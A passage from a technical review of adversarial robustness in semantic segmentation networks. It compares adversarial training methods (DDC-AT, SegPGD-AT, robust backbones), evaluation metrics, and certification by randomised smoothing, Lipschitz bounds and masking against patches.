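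DDC-AT trains a network with three output branches on a shared backbone. Clean pixels whose predicted labels change under attack go to an auxiliary branch. All other clean pixels, and every pixel of the perturbed images, go to the main branch. A third branch learns to predict which of these two branches each pixel belongs in. The idea is that the clean pixels in the auxiliary branch are hard to learn alongside perturbed ones, so they start out separately and move to the main branch as attacks stop changing their labels. Only the main branch is kept after training.

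On Pascal VOC, PSPNet trained with DDC-AT scored 33.8% mIoU under a six-iteration attack with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), compared with 27.9% after plain adversarial training and 5.4% after ordinary training. The DDC-AT model's clean mIoU was 76.0%, less than one point below the ordinary network's. Xu and colleagues reported that using 10 or 20 iterations changed the results by no more than 2.5 points, and took this as a sign that the scores had converged. Gu and colleagues later used longer attacks, which reduced the DDC-AT model's score much further.

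Even in the original results, the Carlini-Wagner attack, a method from classification, reduced the ordinary PSPNet to 3.3% but left the DDC-AT version at 67.4%, twice its score under the six-iteration attack. At least one of the attacks therefore missed damaging perturbations on the defended network.

Gu and colleagues' own method, SegPGD-AT, uses SegPGD as the training attack, with three or seven steps. It kept the half-clean batches.

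### Ten attacks on the same networks

Halmosi and colleagues re-evaluated both methods with ten attacks at a budget of 8/255. For each image, they kept the result of the most damaging attack. They used the networks published by Xu and colleagues, but trained SegPGD-AT themselves because its original networks weren't available. They also trained versions in which every image in the batch was perturbed. The table gives their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes, in percent.

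| Training | Share of batch perturbed | Clean pixel accuracy | Attacked pixel accuracy | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 93.09 | 0.00 | 66.28 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | Half | 92.80 | 0.01 | 63.90 | 0.01 |
| PGD | Half | 92.52 | 0.03 | 61.85 | 0.04 |
| SegPGD-AT | Half | 91.77 | 0.01 | 59.71 | 0.01 |
| PGD | All | 83.83 | 51.45 | 32.74 | 16.37 |
| SegPGD-AT | All | 83.32 | 69.84 | 31.19 | 20.29 |

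At this budget, the networks trained on half-perturbed batches were as fragile as the ordinary network. If the training attack had been strong, networks this fragile would have had a very high loss on the perturbed half of every batch. The training attack therefore probably missed perturbations that the ten later attacks found.

The short training attack can't be the whole explanation, because PGD training with the same settings gave real robustness when every image was perturbed. The clean half of the batch may keep training the network to use features that work only on clean images, as the non-robust feature account would predict. Halmosi and colleagues did not test batches with between half and all of the images perturbed, and they name this as an open question.

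Robustness also came with much worse performance on clean images. In the SegPGD-AT network trained only on perturbed images, clean pixel accuracy fell by 10 points, but clean mIoU fell by more than half, so the losses must have been concentrated in classes that cover few pixels.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues started from an ImageNet classifier that had already undergone adversarial training at 4/255, a budget at which the ordinary ImageNet classifiers that usually supply the backbone have no robustness. They added a randomly initialised decoder and continued adversarial training on segmentation, perturbing every image with plain cross-entropy PGD. Training with the losses they had designed for their attacks brought no improvement.

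The table gives pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC, measured with SEA, for UPerNet with the smallest ConvNeXt backbone. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
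| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 |

The networks in the first two rows differ only in their starting weights, yet one is fragile and the other keeps most of its accuracy at 4/255. What the classifier has learned can therefore determine whether the segmentation network becomes robust. This is the best evidence so far that segmentation networks inherit some of their fragility from classification.

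However, longer training can remove the advantage of starting from a robust backbone. A network that started from an ordinary backbone and trained for 300 epochs with five attack steps matched the one that started from a robust backbone and trained for 50 epochs. On this dataset, the robust start mostly saved training time. On ADE20K, the robust start was still ahead after 128 epochs, with 55.5% against 52.2% at 4/255, but without a longer run, it is unclear whether the gap would close.

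There are two other possible explanations for the gain. The robust backbone had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet, so its network received far more adversarial training in total. The robust weights may also make the short training attack more effective from the start, in which case the gain would come more from optimisation than from inherited features. A cleaner test would freeze a robust backbone, train only the decoder on clean images, and measure how much robustness remains. In all the runs in the table, the whole network was also adversarially trained on segmentation.

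The robustness of the classifier only partly predicts that of the segmentation network built on it. The robust ResNet-50 classifier kept 35.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 49.5% for ConvNeXt, and it also gave the weaker segmentation network on Pascal VOC. But on ADE20K, Segmenter with a vision transformer did better at 8/255 than UPerNet with ConvNeXt (33.3% against 26.4%), even though its backbone was the less robust ImageNet classifier, at 44.4%. Segmenter uses global attention, so drawing on the whole image for each prediction evidently doesn't prevent a network from becoming fairly robust to whole-image attacks. The two networks also differ in size and decoder, so the comparison is only weak evidence that attention helps.

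### Why small objects remain exposed

Halmosi and colleagues also ran their ten attacks on the ConvNeXt networks from Croce and colleagues. Pixel accuracy stayed high, with the smallest version keeping 71.84% at 8/255, almost the same as under SEA. The results were much worse when averaged a different way.

The usual mIoU is class-wise. It adds up the pixels of each class over all $N$ images before computing the ratio. The image-wise version computes the ratio within each image and then averages. Halmosi and colleagues call the two CmIoU and NmIoU:

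$$\mathrm{CmIoU}=\frac1C\sum_c\frac{\sum_n I_{cn}}{\sum_n U_{cn}},\qquad \mathrm{NmIoU}=\frac1N\sum_n\Big(\frac1C\sum_c\frac{I_{cn}}{U_{cn}}\Big)$$

$C$ is the number of classes, and $I_{cn}$ and $U_{cn}$ are the intersection and the union for class $c$ in image $n$.

Suppose one image contains a bird of 50,000 pixels and another contains a bird of 1,000 pixels. An attack makes the network miss a tenth of the large bird and all of the small one. The class-wise ratio for birds is 45,000/51,000, or 0.88. The image-wise ratios are 0.9 and 0, which average 0.45. If each image has 250,000 pixels and the network labels the background correctly, pixel accuracy is still 98.8%.

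Under attack, the smallest ConvNeXt network's class-wise mIoU fell from 72.09% to 32.79%, while its image-wise mIoU fell from 74.07% to 13.20%. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the network keeps some robustness on large objects at the expense of small ones. Their example images support this, since the attacks delete small birds completely but leave much of a large one.

The image-wise score may exaggerate the effect. If an attack makes the network label a few pixels as a class that isn't in the image, that class has a ratio of 0 and lowers the image's average, even if the network still segments every real object well. Reporting the share of correct pixels separately for objects of different sizes would measure the bias more directly.

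The training loss is one likely reason for the bias. It averages over pixels, so an object of 1,000 pixels contributes about 0.4% of the loss in the 473×473 crops that Croce and colleagues used, and making that object robust hardly lowers the loss. Small objects may also have fewer large, stable features. If so, giving them more weight in training would help only a little.

Background pixels can also inflate accuracy, since they make up 74% of the Pascal VOC validation set. Under attack, the PSPNet trained with SegPGD on fully perturbed batches kept an accuracy of 46.15% over the whole image but only 9.06% with the background excluded, compared with 52.99% for the smallest ConvNeXt network on the same non-background pixels. The PSPNet's clean accuracy of 79.12% was not far above the 74% it could have reached by labelling everything as background.

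### The newest robust networks

The published tests differ too much in strength to show which robust segmentation network is now the strongest. EroSeg-AT, the January 2026 method from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, has been tested only against fairly short attacks. The networks from Croce and colleagues are older but much better tested, and Matyasko and colleagues still used them as robust targets in 2026.

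### Certification by randomised smoothing

An attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound that holds for every perturbation within a stated radius. Formal verification, which analyses a network's calculations directly, is too slow for most segmentation networks. Even the leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*.

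Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and gives each pixel the label that wins the vote. A perturbation much smaller than the noise can't change the vote shares by much. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a label's true share of the vote is above $\tau$, the label stays the same for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

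where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For $\sigma=0.2$ and $\tau=0.80$, the radius is about 0.17 on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

SegCertify, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2021, runs the model on a limited number of noisy copies of an image to estimate how often it assigns each pixel the same class. Because these estimates can be wrong, SegCertify tests every pixel statistically and limits the probability of even one false guarantee in the image. It abstains on pixels where the votes across copies aren't conclusive.

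The more pixels an image has, the more noisy copies this requires. A label with a true share of only $\tau$ can still win all $n$ votes, with probability $\tau^n$. To keep the total risk at 0.001 over the million pixels of a 1024×1024 image, $\tau^n$ must be below about $10^{-9}$. For a radius of 0.17, this takes at least 95 unanimous votes with $\sigma=0.2$, or 51 with $\sigma=0.4$. A defender limited to 60 copies must therefore use stronger noise, which makes the network less accurate.

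### Lipschitz certificates

The December 2025 method in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* needs only one pass through the network. It builds a version of DeepLabV3 whose layers limit how much a change can grow on its way to the output. The whole network $f$ then satisfies

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

with a known Lipschitz constant $L$. To change a pixel's label, the attacker has to close the gap $m_i$ between its two highest class scores. The cheapest way is to lower the top score by $m_i/2$ and raise the other by the same amount, which is a change of length $m_i/\sqrt2$. A correctly labelled pixel is therefore safe up to a radius of

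$$R_i=\frac{m_i}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The limit on the output applies to all pixels together, so an attacker has to divide it between the pixels under attack. Changing a set $S$ of pixels is possible only if

$$\sum_{i\in S}R_i^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

Sorting the pixels by radius and adding the squared radii, smallest first, until the sum reaches $\varepsilon^2$ gives the largest number of pixels that could change. If every pixel had a radius of 0.001, a perturbation of size 0.1 could change at most 10,000 of them, or about 1% of a 1024×1024 image.

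The Lipschitz guarantee turns the argument that many outputs protect a network into a proof, but it has the same weakness, because the 10,000 pixels could all belong to one pedestrian. SegCertify's guarantee is more specific, since it identifies the pixels whose labels can't change, but it holds only with high probability, while the Lipschitz guarantee is certain.

The table compares the two methods on 1024×1024-pixel Cityscapes images. Certified accuracy is the share of pixels guaranteed to be correct under the worst perturbation, counting abstentions as errors.

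| $\ell_2$ radius | Method | Passes | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, $\sigma=0.3$ | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, $\sigma=0.2$ | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, $\sigma=0.4$ | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, $\sigma=0.2$ | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

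With enough passes, smoothing certifies more pixels than the Lipschitz method but takes about 600 times as long, or roughly a minute. Much of that time seems avoidable. Going from 60 to 120 passes added only 3 seconds, so the statistical tests probably take up most of the minute. Each test's result depends only on the number of votes for the winning label, so a program could look it up in a short table. At 0.05 seconds per pass, 120 passes would then take about 6 seconds, still 60 times as long as the Lipschitz method.

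Smoothing's accuracy comes partly from the network it uses. SegCertify ran on an unconstrained DeepLabV3, which is more accurate than a Lipschitz-constrained network. When both methods certified the same Lipschitz network on small images of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to do better than the Lipschitz bound.

Schuchardt and colleagues' localised smoothing method gives stronger guarantees by exploiting a pixel label's dependence mostly on nearby content. It is even slower, reportedly using 153,600 noisy copies and taking 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image.

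These radii are all tiny. Spread evenly over the 3.1 million colour values of a 1024×1024 image, an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.1 changes each value by only 0.014/255. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a norm of about 56. The certified accuracies therefore aren't comparable with the scores for adversarial training, and they don't measure robustness to attacks at the usual budget.

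The guarantee can also be weak in medical use. For a network that marks polyps in endoscopy images, the method could guarantee only that a perturbation of size 0.1 would make the network miss at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels, and one of size 0.3 at most 87.1%. The actual share missed may be smaller, because the bound allows output changes that no real perturbation could produce. The method also does not yet cover transformers, because standard attention has no Lipschitz constant.

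### Masking certificates against patches

An attacker can make a patch as bright as they like, so a limit on how much pixel values change is little use. Masking relies instead on the patch covering only a small area. The defender hides part of the image, fills the gap using the surrounding pixels, segments the result, and repeats this with other parts hidden.

A square patch up to 51 pixels wide covers at most about 1% of a 512×512 image. To detect such a patch, a defender can make nine copies of the image, each with a different vertical strip 102 pixels wide masked out. The strips overlap enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is, and that copy looks exactly as it would have without the patch. If the model gives a pixel the same label in all nine copies and the full image when there is no patch, an attacker can't change the label in the full image without making it disagree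 with at least one copy. The defender is therefore guaranteed to detect the change, but the method takes ten passes through the model and doesn't recover the right label.

A majority vote can recover a pixel's original label despite the patch. The defender divides the image into strips 51 pixels wide and makes five copies, each showing every fifth strip. The patch touches at most two neighbouring strips, so it affects at most two copies. If the network gives a pixel the same label in all five copies without the patch, it still gives that label in at least three with the patch, enough for a majority. This takes only five passes, but the network has to label the scene from a fifth of the image at a time, so fewer pixels are likely to get the same label in all five copies.

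Both versions depend on inferring hidden content from context. According to the context explanation, this same ability lets a patch affect distant pixels.

### Which defences test a cause

Adversarial training, randomised smoothing and Lipschitz constraints all limit how much the output changes. They could work equally well whether the cause were context, fragile features or something else, so their success doesn't favour one explanation over another. The same is true of removing the perturbation by denoising the image before segmentation. Croce and colleagues point out that denoising defences for segmentation have been tested only with limited attacks, and that stronger attacks defeated similar defences for classifiers.

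Other defences target one suspected cause and leave most of the network unchanged. The Robust Attention Mechanism caps the weight of any one token, the penalty that Saha and colleagues added to YOLOv2 discourages the use of evidence from outside an object, and Robust FlowNetC widens the receptive field before matching. If such a defence works against an attack that takes it into account, its success is evidence that the suspected cause contributes to the vulnerability. The robust backbone falls between these defences and general ones, because it changes where the features come from but relies on a general method to make them robust.

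Adversarial training can still help identify causes if researchers examine what it changed. The networks from Croce and colleagues are public, and they still classify most pixels correctly under perturbations of up to 4/255. Repeating Nakka and Salzmann's distance test on these networks and on normally trained versions of the same architectures would show whether training against whole-image attacks also reduces the influence of distant pixels. If distant perturbations still worked, that would suggest that robust features alone don't remove the vulnerability that context creates.
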